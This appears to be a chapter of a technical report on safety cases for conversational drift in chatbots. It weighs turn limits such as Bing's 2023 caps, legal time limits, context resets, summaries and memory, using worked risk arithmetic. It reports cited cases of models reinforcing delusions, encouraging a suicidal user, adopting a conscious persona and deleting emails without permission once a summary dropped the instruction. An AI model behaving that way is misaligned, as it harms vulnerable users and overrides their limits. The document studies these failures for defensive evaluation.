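The marshmallow experiment provides better evidence for an effect of length. The agents that worked alone received almost the same message at every step, with only the number of elapsed minutes changing, so no user became more emotional or insistent. If the late rise in failures in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also holds for those agents, it has to come from the growing transcript or the minute count itself. The agents' stated reasons fit either explanation, because agents that failed late mentioned fatigue and accumulated waiting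 far more often than those that failed early. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people talk about long waits. The Claude results can't show whether length itself has an effect, because a simulated user who is steering toward harm sends worse messages late in the conversation by design.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. A tester would take late messages from conversations that drifted and send each one in three settings: in a fresh session, after thirty turns of coding help, and after its original history. If the model's replies are equally bad in all three, the message itself is responsible. If they are bad only after the original history, the earlier content is responsible. If they are bad after both the coding help and the original history but not in a fresh session, length alone is enough to cause the problem. Some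 messages, such as "so should I just do it?", make no sense without what came before, and the tester would have to rewrite them to stand alone, which changes them a little. The company in the medicine example could run this experiment on its own logs before deciding whether to limit turns or clear the context. The results could differ between medicine questions and late-night conversations about loneliness.

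## Turn limits

A turn limit closes a session after a set number of turns, K. How much harm that prevents depends on how the risk per turn changes over the session and on what users do after it closes. Microsoft publicly tried such a limit on its Bing chatbot in 2023.

### The Bing caps of 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot attached, in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, mentioned a few two-hour chat sessions. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or didn't fit its intended tone. The morning after the post appeared, GeekWire reported, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described an encounter with Bing that had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep.

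Microsoft suspected two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A turn limit addresses the first, because that kind of confusion needs a long history. It does less about the second, because a user can be hostile from the first message.

On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day. It explained in another *The new Bing & Edge* post that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest that few people would miss the very long sessions, but they don't show how often long sessions went wrong. They also leave out conversations that ran past 5 turns but stayed under 50 messages, which the cap also cut short.

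Microsoft first raised the caps the following Tuesday, to 6 turns a session and 60 a day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). In *The new Bing and Edge*, its post about the change, Microsoft said it had introduced the limits after "a handful of cases" in which long sessions confused the model. It added that it wouldn't typically find such sessions in internal testing, and that many users wanted longer chats back.

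Microsoft then raised the caps every week or two. Digital Trends reported a daily cap of 100 turns from 24 February, and soon afterwards caps of 10 turns a session and 120 a day. By the end of March, the caps had risen to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*) and then to 20 and 200 (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023). On 1 June, Microsoft raised them to 30 and 300 (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, 2023), which made the session cap six times what it had been less than four months earlier.

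At 20 turns, the cap no longer kept sessions below the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. If turns 15 to 20 had become safe by then, something other than the cap had made them safe. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes one candidate, a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. This could plausibly have fixed the confusion, and a safety case written then would have needed evidence about the tagging rather than the cap.

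The June increase also applied to old conversations. Microsoft told users in its release notes that they could continue chats that had hit the previous limit. A session that had stopped at turn 20 could therefore continue to turn 30 with its history intact. Anyone who had counted those sessions as safely finished would have had to revise the count.

In April 2024, Microsoft removed both limits for licensed commercial customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365, its assistant for office software (Microsoft, 2024). The company's current note on Copilot for individuals lists many mitigations but no turn limit (Microsoft, 2026).

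### What Microsoft measured

Microsoft had the means to measure the effect of its turn limit. *The new Bing* (2023), the company's document on its approach to responsible AI, presents the limit as a response to "conversational drift" and describes a system for testing harmful content. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a conversational agent played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines the team had refined until the model's labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft updated these measurements whenever the product changed. Running the same templates with and without the limit, and recording the turn of each failure, would have measured the risk per turn both below and above the limit.

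Microsoft's posts and documents on the cap give no failure rate, no count of failures by turn, no comparison from before and after 17 February, and no figures on how many people started a new session and carried on. When the session cap rose from eight to ten, a Microsoft vice president cited "steady progress with quality of experience", and Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* noted that he offered no specifics. Microsoft tested the increase to 20 before confirming it, which was a sensible way to collect data on turns that the old cap had prevented, but it published no count of trial sessions or failures. If it had reported that 100,000 trial sessions went through turns 16 to 20 without a failure, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the risk over those five turns.

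The public reports hint that Bing's risk of failure per turn rose as sessions got longer. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 sessions lasted four turns and the other ten lasted fifty. If the risk per turn were constant, only about 8% of failures would come after turn 14, because only about 8% of turns would. But Microsoft described the trouble as happening in sessions of 15 or more questions. Two other explanations could produce the same reports. People who set out to provoke a chatbot tend to keep going, and newspapers are more likely to cover a two-hour exchange than one odd reply.

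The cap was still reasonable. Microsoft's product was misbehaving in long sessions, and the company could impose a limit within two days of describing the problem. But nobody can calculate a risk reduction factor from what Microsoft published, so the Bing episode doesn't justify credit for a turn limit in someone else's safety case.

### What a hard limit guarantees

If the counter works, no session passes turn K. The chance of at least one failure in a session is then at most 1 − S(K), and the safety case needs no evidence about later turns.

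A turn limit reduces the evidence a company needs, because none of the experiments described earlier went past twenty steps. A company that caps sessions at 15 turns can compare its product with those results, while a company with no cap needs evidence from much longer sessions.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on the model. A user who talks the assistant out of its usual character doesn't change the counter, so drift affects a turn limit less than it affects a control that relies on the model's own judgement. The counter is easy to test, too.

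The weak point of a turn limit is the definition of a turn. One turn can be a one-line question or ten pasted pages. Some products would count six versions of a regenerated reply as one turn. Editing an early message may start a new branch with a new count. If the harm grows with the amount of text in the context, as it might where the conversation history causes the drift, a cap on total words would track the risk more closely than a cap on turns. The company should settle on a definition before it collects data, because a per-turn risk measured with one definition doesn't carry over to another.

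A session limit doesn't bound how much a person uses the product. Bing's first caps allowed ten five-turn sessions a day, and Bing prompted the user to start a new topic after the fifth turn. A daily cap does bound exposure, but only for one account on one day. If every turn has the same 0.1% risk of failure, someone who uses all 50 turns has a 4.9% chance of at least one failure that day. The chance is 26% at 300 turns a day, and 78% over a month at 50 turns a day.

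Turn limits also apply to accounts, and a person can open more than one. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, describes a user whom OpenAI had banned eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in Canada. OpenAI discovered afterwards that she had opened another account. The ban didn't keep her off the product, so a daily turn limit can't be expected to stop people who want to continue.

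### One long session or ten short ones

In this example, a person wants 50 turns with a chatbot, the number Bing first allowed per day. Without a limit, they have all 50 in one session. With a limit of five turns per session, they either stop after the first session or start nine more. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for three invented patterns of per-turn risk.

| Per-turn risk | One session of 50 turns | One session of 5 turns, then the user leaves | Ten sessions of 5 turns |
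|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 0.0001 times the turn number | 12.0% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Flat: 0.001 at every turn | 4.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Early spike: 0.01 at turn 1, then 0.0001 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The last column assumes that risk resets with each new session, so every session's first turn is equally risky, and that the user keeps restarting until they have had all 50 turns.

In the rising pattern, the turn numbers from 1 to 50 add up to 1,275, so the per-turn risks add up to 0.1275, and the chance of at least one failure is a little lower, at 12.0%. In a five-turn session, the turn numbers add up to 15, so ten such sessions have a combined risk of about 0.015. The limit cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 because no session reaches the later, riskier turns.

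With a flat risk, the limit makes no difference to a user who restarts, because fifty turns carry the same total risk however the user divides them. The factor is 1. With an early spike, a user who restarts is nearly seven times as likely to see a failure as without the limit, because they go through the dangerous first turn ten times instead of once.

A company that measures failures per session would miss this. Its figures would come from the first two columns, where the limit seems to reduce failures by a factor of 80 with rising risk, about 10 with flat risk and 1.4 with the early spike. For people who restart, the factors are 8, 1 and about 0.15, and the last means that failures increase. Failures per session fall partly because people have more, shorter sessions. The company has to count failures per person, over a period long enough to include the restarts.

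In practice, some users leave at the limit and others restart. Suppose the risk is the same on every turn, and half of the users who reach the limit restart until they have had all 50 turns, while the other half leave for good. The average chance of a failure then falls from 4.9% to about 2.7%, a factor of 1.8. With the early spike, the limit raises the average chance of a failure if more than about 5% of users restart all nine times.

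Part of this benefit comes from people using the product less. If the risk is the same at every turn, a limit that drives away half of the users who reach it prevents failures by reducing use, as a slow server would. A safety case can count those failures as prevented, since they no longer happen in the product. But it should make clear that the reduction depends on lower use, because it can no longer count them if a redesign makes restarting easier.

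### How users respond to a limit

People who know that they have five turns may get to the point faster. Microsoft soon added a turn counter to Bing so that users could see where they were in a conversation, according to its release notes. The counter also lets users plan. Someone who would have spent ten turns on small talk before asking about their medicine may now ask at turn 2.

In the rising pattern, if risk climbs five times as fast in the short sessions because users compress the same emotional or argumentative build-up into fewer messages, ten sessions of five turns have a 7.2% chance of a failure rather than 1.5%. The limit then reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 8. At eight and a half times the original pace, the limit has no benefit. No experiment described so far measured how much faster people escalate when they know about a limit, and a simulated user won't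 show this effect unless the tester tells it about the limit and lets it plan.

A new session may also start with context from the old one, either because the user pastes in a summary or because the product has a memory feature. If each session effectively resumes where the last one stopped, the ten short sessions are equivalent to the long one, and the chance of a failure goes back to 12.0%.

Some people will take the conversation to another product. Suppose the medicine app's limit prevents 90 instances of bad advice a day, but 30 of those users then get the same advice from a rival with no turn limit. The company's count falls from 100 to 10, a factor of ten, while the number of people who get the advice falls from 100 to 40, a factor of 2.5. A safety case normally covers one product, so the company may claim the factor of ten, but a regulator who wants to know whether people are safer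 needs the factor of 2.5. If the same company owns both products, it should count the harms from the second one too.

Turn limits also cut off long sessions that were going well. Bing users told Microsoft that they wanted longer chats to search more effectively, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash on social media. The California analysis quotes research on companion chatbots (systems built for ongoing social conversation) in which people valued constant availability and company during stress, loss or illness. A 40-turn limit may end the only conversation that someone with little access to other people has that day.

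A safety case should include the harms that turn limits themselves cause. A person who has just described suicidal thoughts and then sees a closed text box may be worse off than if the conversation had continued. In the medicine app, someone may reach the limit after reading that they should taper a dose but before reading how slowly to do it. The company can reduce these harms by warning users a few turns ahead and by using the last message to direct them to a person or service that can help. It then has to test how conversations end as carefully as it tests the replies.

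The drawbacks of a turn limit also give developers a reason to raise K. Microsoft raised Bing's limit at every revision, and when the limit was only four days old, the company had already announced that it intended to raise it further. A safety case that relies on a small K should therefore specify who may change it and what evidence they need first. To raise K from 15 turns to 20, for example, they would need evidence of the per-turn risk for turns 16 to 20.

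### Time limits and break reminders

Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on elapsed time rather than turn counts. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, required operators to remind users they knew to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot was not human, but users could continue the conversation afterwards.

California has replaced that rule with a stricter one. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the default settings for a child must limit continuous use to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account. Most of the law's requirements, including these, start to apply on 1 July 2027.

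The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), resolves only some of the questions that Bing's caps raised. The two-hour limit covers all the companion chatbots under one operator's control, so a child can't reset the clock by switching characters within an app, but can still spend two hours on each of several companies' chatbots. The text doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins, so two one-hour sessions might be only minutes apart. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages has to apply the child protections to everyone, which would put adults under the time limits too.

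New York relies on notices and rules about content. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains that since November 2025, operators there have had to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. A second law, in force from January 2027, bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors "at any point during" an interaction. This ban resembles a limit on the risk of each turn, and it does not limit the length of the conversation.

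Companies have introduced both kinds of measure. According to the California analysis, Meta's parental controls for its chatbots include daily time limits, and Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, added screen-time notifications and announced a ban on users under 18. Microsoft says Copilot "may remind users to take a break" after a long, continuous conversation.

A time limit that closes the session works like a turn limit with an uncertain K. At one turn a minute, an hour is 60 turns, which is twelve times Bing's first session cap and past the medicine app's cut-off at 40. A fast typist or a voice conversation could fit in three times as many. An operator that wants a one-hour limit to count in its safety case has to know how many turns its fastest users take in an hour and bound the risk up to that number. California's lawmakers probably had overuse and dependence in mind as much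 as failures late in a conversation, and minutes may well be the better unit for those harms.

The two-hour daily limit is the more useful part for a safety case because a child can't reset it by starting a new session. The law's default settings also turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations (with exceptions for users aged 16 and over), which makes it more likely that a new session starts afresh.

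A reminder protects people only if they act on it. Process engineers would call it an alarm, and the person meant to respond has had no training or drills and may be the person in danger. Suppose a reminder appears before the dangerous part of every conversation and 30% of users stop. If those at risk stop as often as everyone else, the failure probability is 0.7 and the factor is about 1.4. People who are deeply absorbed or in distress probably stop less often than average, so the true factor is likely closer to 1.

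Three-hour reminders also deserve less credit because they come late. At one turn a minute, the first arrives at turn 180 and can't prevent anything that happened earlier. The California analysis lists an alleged case from 2025 in which a 23-year-old in Texas, with a loaded gun and a suicide note in his car, talked to ChatGPT for four hours while it encouraged him. A reminder every three hours would have appeared once. A one-hour hard limit would have ended the session much sooner, but he was too old for California's child settings, and nobody knows whether he would have opened another session.

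Adam's Law may eventually lead to better evidence. Operators must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Independent audits, due from 2029 for larger operators, must describe the testing behind each mitigation. An operator that tested its time limit by counting harmful replies per child per week, with and without the limit, would have the figure that a safety case needs.

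### How much credit a turn limit can earn

In the medicine example, 100 conversations a day would end in bad advice without the limit, 10 of them by turn 40 and 90 later. A cut-off at turn 40 doesn't prevent the first 10. Let r be the share of the other 90 in which the user restarts and gets the bad advice anyway. That leaves 10 + 90r cases of bad advice a day, so the risk reduction factor is 100/(10 + 90r).

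The factor is 10 only if r is zero. If one in ten of the prevented harms comes back through a restart, the factor falls to 5.3, and if half of them do, it falls to 1.8. The company's claim of no more than one harm in 100,000 conversations needs the full factor of 10, so a few restarts a day would make the claim false even if the counter never failed.

If only 4 of the 100 harms happen by turn 25, setting the limit that early would leave 4 + 96r harms, and the factor would stay at 10 or above as long as r is no more than about 6%. But an earlier limit interrupts more people, including many who are in the middle of something, and this may raise r, so the company can't choose K from the risk curve alone.

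Evidence for r has to come from real users. The company can search its logs for people who return to the same subject within a day or so of reaching the limit, and grade the replies they get. A better method is to introduce the limit to randomly chosen accounts first and compare harms per account with and without it. The company has to randomize by account rather than by session, because otherwise one person's restarts could fall on both sides of the comparison.

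The medicine app is large enough for this to give a clear result in a week. In that time, a tenth of its accounts would have about 70 harms without the limit. With the limit, a tenth would have 7 if no restarts led to harm, and about 39 if half of the prevented harms happened after a restart instead. A company that already expects the limit to work may be unwilling to withhold it from anyone, but if the launch takes a week anyway, randomising the order won't make it longer. People who reach the limit and never return should get a short survey, because the company can't tell from the logs whether they stopped or went to a rival.

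Besides the restart data, the safety case needs per-turn risk on both sides of K, measured with the limit off and the real system prompt on, and a record of how often the counter was working in each version of the app. With all three, the company can claim the factor it measured per person, up to the default ceiling of 10. If it knows that risk rises steeply but has no restart data, it could defend a factor of about 2 at most, and only if it can argue that r is below about 0.4. If it has measured neither per-turn risk nor restarts, the credit should be 1. A reminder that users can dismiss should also get 1 until a trial shows that people at risk stop when they see it.

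For users who are trying to get a harmful answer, the credit is 1 even with good data on everyone else, because they will open a new session as often as they need to. Only a daily cap slows them down, and they can get around it by making a second account.

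## Context resets

Unlike a turn limit, a context reset lets the conversation continue, so any benefit has to come from safer replies rather than from people leaving.

Developers use the word "reset" for four quite different operations:

| Operation | What the model sees next | What can carry drift across |
|---|---|---|
| Full clear | The system prompt and the user's new message | Files still attached to the session |
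| Dropping the oldest turns | The system prompt, the most recent turns and the new message | The recent turns, which are often the most drifted |
| Replacing the history with a summary | The system prompt, the summary, often the last turn or two, and the new message | The summary and any turns kept word for word |
| New session with stored memory | The system prompt, saved notes about the user and the new message | The notes, and any files the model can still open |

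After any of the four, the user can also paste old text back in. (Bing's caps ended with a prompt to start a new topic, which was in effect a full clear.)

Some of these operations exist mainly to save space. *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's reference for a setting that drops items from the beginning of a conversation when it outgrows the model's context. Summarising, which developers call compaction, serves the same purpose. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, gives its full procedure. The model gets an instruction to write a handoff summary for another agent, covering progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps. The new context holds the original task, that summary, and the latest action with its result.

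A developer can read a summary like that and check it for drift. OpenAI's own compaction feature instead returns an item that its guide describes as opaque and not intended for people to interpret, so a company that uses it has to rely on testing the model's behaviour.

### The fresh-session comparison

A safety case that credits a reset relies on the claim that the model afterwards behaves as it does at the start of a session. Per-turn risk goes back to h(1) and develops from there as it would in a new conversation. (For a model with an early spike in risk, that is a bad place to go back to.)

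To test whether a reset undoes drift, a company takes conversations long enough that the model may have drifted, applies the reset and sends a set of prompts. It sends the same prompts in fresh sessions and compares the replies. It also needs a group of conversations that continue without a reset, to show whether the model had drifted.

Suppose the model fails on 10% of the prompts without a reset, 3% after one and 1% in fresh sessions. The claim that a reset makes the model behave as it does in a fresh session is then false, but the reset still cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.3. Small differences take many prompts to measure. If the failure rates after a reset and in fresh sessions are both near 5%, the company needs about 900 prompts in each group to estimate the difference to within two percentage points.

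A full clear passes this test almost automatically, since the model receives the same text in both cases unless there is a bug. It can still be useless, because if the latest message causes most of the drift, as Lu and colleagues concluded, a fresh session will produce the bad reply too. So the prompts have to be messages that users really send late in conversations, and the credit given to a reset has to be based on how differently the model behaves in continued conversations and after the reset.

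Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran a version of this comparison on seven small open models. A scripted user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, moving from mild suggestion to insistence. Shnaidman then applied one of several repairs and measured how much probability the model still gave the wrong answer, compared with a clean context. Each model was tested on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 pairings of model and question set.

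Telling the model to ignore the earlier pressure and having the user retract the claim each restored normal behaviour in only 2 of the 14 pairings. A neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the history restored it in all 14. For Mistral 7B on the harder questions, the probability of the wrong answer was 9% in a clean context, 92% under pressure, and still 75% after an instruction to start over. A safety case therefore shouldn't credit an instruction to disregard the earlier conversation as a context reset.

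Neutral conversations of similar length left no such effect, so in this experiment the content of the history did the damage.

### How much the old conversation matters

Two studies of delusional conversations held the user's latest message fixed and varied what came before it.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replayed chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The model under test answered a message from the logs after seeing up to 20 of the messages before it, and in a further experiment after seeing several hundred more. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with another 350 earlier messages added. Dropping those 350 messages would therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 1.4, though this figure is rough because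 not every conversation had that much earlier history to add.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier conversation can make a model's replies either more or less risky. A researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, playing a user who came to believe that reality was a simulation. The team then gave five other models the same worrying prompts after none of that conversation, after its first 50 turns, and after all of it. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

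GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as history was added. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so clearing its context would still have left a dangerous model. GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and both it and Claude Opus 4.5 did more to protect the user once they had some history. GPT-5.2 quoted the user's earlier statements back to him as signs of over-reliance. The exact scores are rough, because most prompts got only one reply and the three conditions shared twelve prompts, but the split between the models is large.

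Clearing the whole context would therefore have been a good control for GPT-4o but a harmful one for GPT-5.2, so a company can't use results from one model to justify counting resets in another model's safety case.

Resets also help with ordinary work. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested a reset method on tasks whose requirements emerge over several messages. The method beat keeping the full context in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 percentage points. On 100 coding conversations not selected for difficulty, it scored 92%, compared with 83% for keeping the full context. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) found a much smaller benefit from letting users branch off from a cluttered conversation. Response quality rose by 2.5% over 30 scenarios, while the context shrank by 58%. These results make it more plausible that old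 text misleads models, but they measure task quality, so a safety case can't derive a risk reduction factor from them.

### Drift that survives a partial reset

Dropping the oldest turns can leave most of the pressure's effect in place. Shnaidman took the five pairings with the largest effects and removed the pressure in stages. With the full history, the wrong answer's probability was 0.46 higher than in a clean context. Removing the strongest turn reduced the excess to 0.41, removing the medium and strong turns reduced it to 0.28, and only removing all the pressure brought it to zero. The script put its strongest pressure last, so a product that drops the oldest turns would delete the mildest messages first.

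Early turns can also affect an agent's behavior after they have left its context. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), an agent explored a maze while seeing only its latest six steps. The quality of its first four steps affected how well it did over the next 60, probably because at each step it imitated the ones before. With a method that cut the history much shorter, the agent did well regardless of how it had started.

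A summary's content depends on who writes it and on the instructions they follow. Shnaidman's neutral summary stated that no user claim should count as verified evidence. A normal handoff summary covers progress and key decisions, which in a delusional conversation may be the delusion itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. A model that has spent two hours telling someone they've made a historic discovery will plausibly include the discovery in the summary as a fact.

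Stored memory can even carry more drift than the conversation it came from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated short chats in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked a question on the same subject. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's view. For GPT-5.2 on moral dilemmas, the results were:

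| What GPT-5.2 had in its context | Switched to the user's view |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier chat | 5.7% |
| Notes from the memory system Zep | 18.1% |
| Notes from the memory system MemOS | 34.3% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 41.2% |

Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens. A company that replaced the full chat with a new session and those notes would have made this failure seven times as common. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the step that extracts the notes, which keeps the user's opinion and loses the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the failure rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user or pushed back, but it fell to 6.9% if the user had conceded the point. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where Mem0 raised the rate from 1.1% to 3.5%.

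*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that decide for themselves what to save. After a five-turn chat in which the user made some claim, the researchers wiped the conversation, kept the agent's notes and files, and asked three neutral questions in a new session. Across 16 models, the answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Some of that gap may arise because agents probably save the more persuasive claims. But in a follow-up with one model, a strong instruction against saving reduced reliance on the claim to the level seen in runs that saved nothing.

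In 38.8% of runs, the claim carried more authority in the saved note than the user had given it. Editing the note afterwards helped more than correcting the agent in conversation, but in one of the two agent frameworks it reduced failures only from about 36% to 30%. *PersistBench* (2026) lists the kinds of note that lead models to echo a user without new pressure: strong beliefs, preferences tied to identity, and claims of expertise. A company that wants credit for new sessions could keep such notes out of memory, or switch memory off.

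### Lost instructions and warning signs

The main drawback of a reset is that it also deletes text that was keeping the conversation safe. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while the instruction was in its context. After the software summarised the history, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. In wider tests, the compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved essentially none of the instructions that users had given at the start.

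Summaries preserve the task better than the restrictions on it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real coding sessions, summaries lost about 6% of the descriptions of what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Losses also accumulated in a separate set of long programming runs with three rules against cheating, where about one rule was missing after the first summary and nearly two after the tenth. A company whose product summarises repeatedly therefore has to test it after many summaries.

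Rules are safer in the system prompt than in conversation history that may be summarised. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule when it had the full conversation history, but after that history was summarised once, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When Chen put the same rules in a system message that the software always preserved, summarising caused no loss. Norms that models learn in training also held up much better than company rules. The medicine company should therefore put "never advise anyone to stop a prescribed medicine" in the system prompt, where it will survive every kind of reset.

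That only works for instructions the company can write in advance, so it can't cover what a particular user later discloses.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a partial solution to the problem of models missing warning signs from earlier conversations. A user may show subtle signs of intending harm in one conversation, then make a related request in a later one that looks ordinary by itself. A model that sees only the later conversation has no reason for concern. The same thing happens within one conversation if a reset removes the warning signs before the user makes the request.

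OpenAI's safety summaries are short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from general memory and personalisation. It also trained ChatGPT to respond to them, for example by calming the situation, withholding details or pointing the user toward safer alternatives. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a note and how long it should be taken into account.

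In OpenAI's internal tests that span several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These are relative gains on difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely in ordinary use. They also combine the effects of the notes and the training.

The risk reduction factor depends on the starting rates, which OpenAI didn't publish. If safe responses in the self-harm tests rose from 60% to 83%, unsafe ones fell from 40% to 17%, a factor of about 2.4. If safe responses rose from 30% to 42%, the factor is only 1.2. Because the safe response rate rose by a relative 39% and can't exceed 100%, it was at most 72% before the update, so at least 28% of the self-harm test conversations ended without the intended safe response. For harm to others, the figure is at least 34%.

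The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower factuality score matters because a wrong note can affect a user's later conversations, as a misconception in ordinary memory can. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes. The notes currently cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't help detect someone assembling a cyberattack from innocent-looking questions spread over several sessions.

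### A reset that helps and one that harms

In Nicholls and colleagues' transcript, a user has talked with a chatbot for 116 turns about living in a simulation. The chatbot has taken the name Anima and claims to be conscious. The user now wants to stop his psychiatric medication, which he thinks dulls his perception of the simulation. Given the whole history, GPT-4o recommended talking to his prescriber, but it also accepted his theory about the drugs and proposed keeping a log of how the "signals" came through without them.

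Clearing the whole context removes Anima and all the earlier agreement, and GPT-4o goes back to answering more cautiously, as it did with no history. The other resets are less likely to work. Keeping the latest twenty turns would keep some of the most delusional ones in the conversation. A summary of "progress and next steps" may well carry the log into the new context. A saved note that the user has administrator rights in the simulation would bring the idea into every new session.

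A user could also paste the old conversation back in. The experiment suggests this might work well, because GPT-4o adopted the Anima persona from a transcript produced by a different model. However, the researchers presented the old replies as GPT-4o's own, and pasting them into a single user message might have less effect.

In the second case, a woman tells the assistant that she plans to kill herself. They talk for an hour, and then the app clears the context. She next asks for help writing a loving letter to her sister and finding someone to take her dog. A model that can see the earlier conversation should recognise that these may be preparations for suicide. Without that context, the model writes a warm letter and lists rehoming charities, which would be a good reply to almost anyone else.

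This reset passes the fresh-session comparison, since any fresh session would produce the same letter. A grader who sees only the new session will also pass the reply. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) checked for a similar problem by scoring 5,657 real conversations with and without the user's accumulated health profile, and measuring how much high-risk advice looked low-risk without it. Graders of a reset likewise need to see the history that the model has lost.

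Suppose the model misses the danger in 20 of 100 such cases with the full history and in 90 after a reset. The reset has a risk reduction factor of 20/90, or about 0.2, so it makes the harm more than four times as common. If a safety note survives the reset in nine cases out of ten and then works as well as the full history, the misses fall to 27, which is far fewer than after a reset without a note but still more than with the full history.

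"Self-harm" is too broad a category for deciding how much credit to give a reset. Moore and colleagues found that a shorter history helped when the user's current messages expressed suicidal thoughts. But in the case of the letter, the only warning is in the history, and a reset would remove it.

### What each kind of reset can earn

A safety case therefore has to credit resets separately for each hazard. The table separates harms caused by the conversation history, such as a shared delusion, from harms that can be recognized only from the history, such as the meaning of the letter or a dangerous project requested in pieces.

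| Reset | Harm that grows out of the history | Harm that only the history reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full clear | The measured factor, up to the default ceiling of 10 | Below 1 |
| Dropping the oldest turns | 1 without tests; probably less than 2 with them | 1 while the warning is still in the kept turns, then below 1 |
| Summary | 1 until tested against fresh sessions, then the measured factor | Below 1 unless tests show that warnings survive repeated summaries |
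| New session with stored memory | 1 without tests; possibly below 1 if the notes record the user's claims | Below 1, or close to 1 with reliable safety notes |

Where the factor is below 1, the safety case has to count the extra harms against whatever the reset prevents elsewhere.

Suppose the medicine company replaces its cut-off at turn 40 with a full context clear. If the late messages would cause 30 of the 90 later failures even in a fresh session, those 30 and the 10 earlier failures remain, so the clear reduces failures by a factor of 2.5. If a tenth of the other 60 also come back because users paste in the earlier advice, 46 remain and the factor falls to about 2.2. The company's claim needs a factor of 10, so a full clear can't support it alone, even if the software clears the context every time.

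The company could also clear the context only in conversations without warning signs. It would then need a detector for those signs, and every disclosure the detector missed would lead to the same mistake as the letter. The company should therefore test the detector on disclosures that are indirect or an hour old, and count how many it misses before the context is cleared.

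## Activation capping

Activation capping adjusts the numbers the model computes while it writes, whereas turn limits and context resets change what it reads. The user sees no interruption, and the model keeps the whole conversation history, so it can still connect a request for a loving letter with a suicide plan mentioned an hour earlier.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer produces an activation for the token, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A single number rarely means much by itself, but some combinations of them do. For example, one combination might be high when the model is about to refuse a request and low when it is about to comply.

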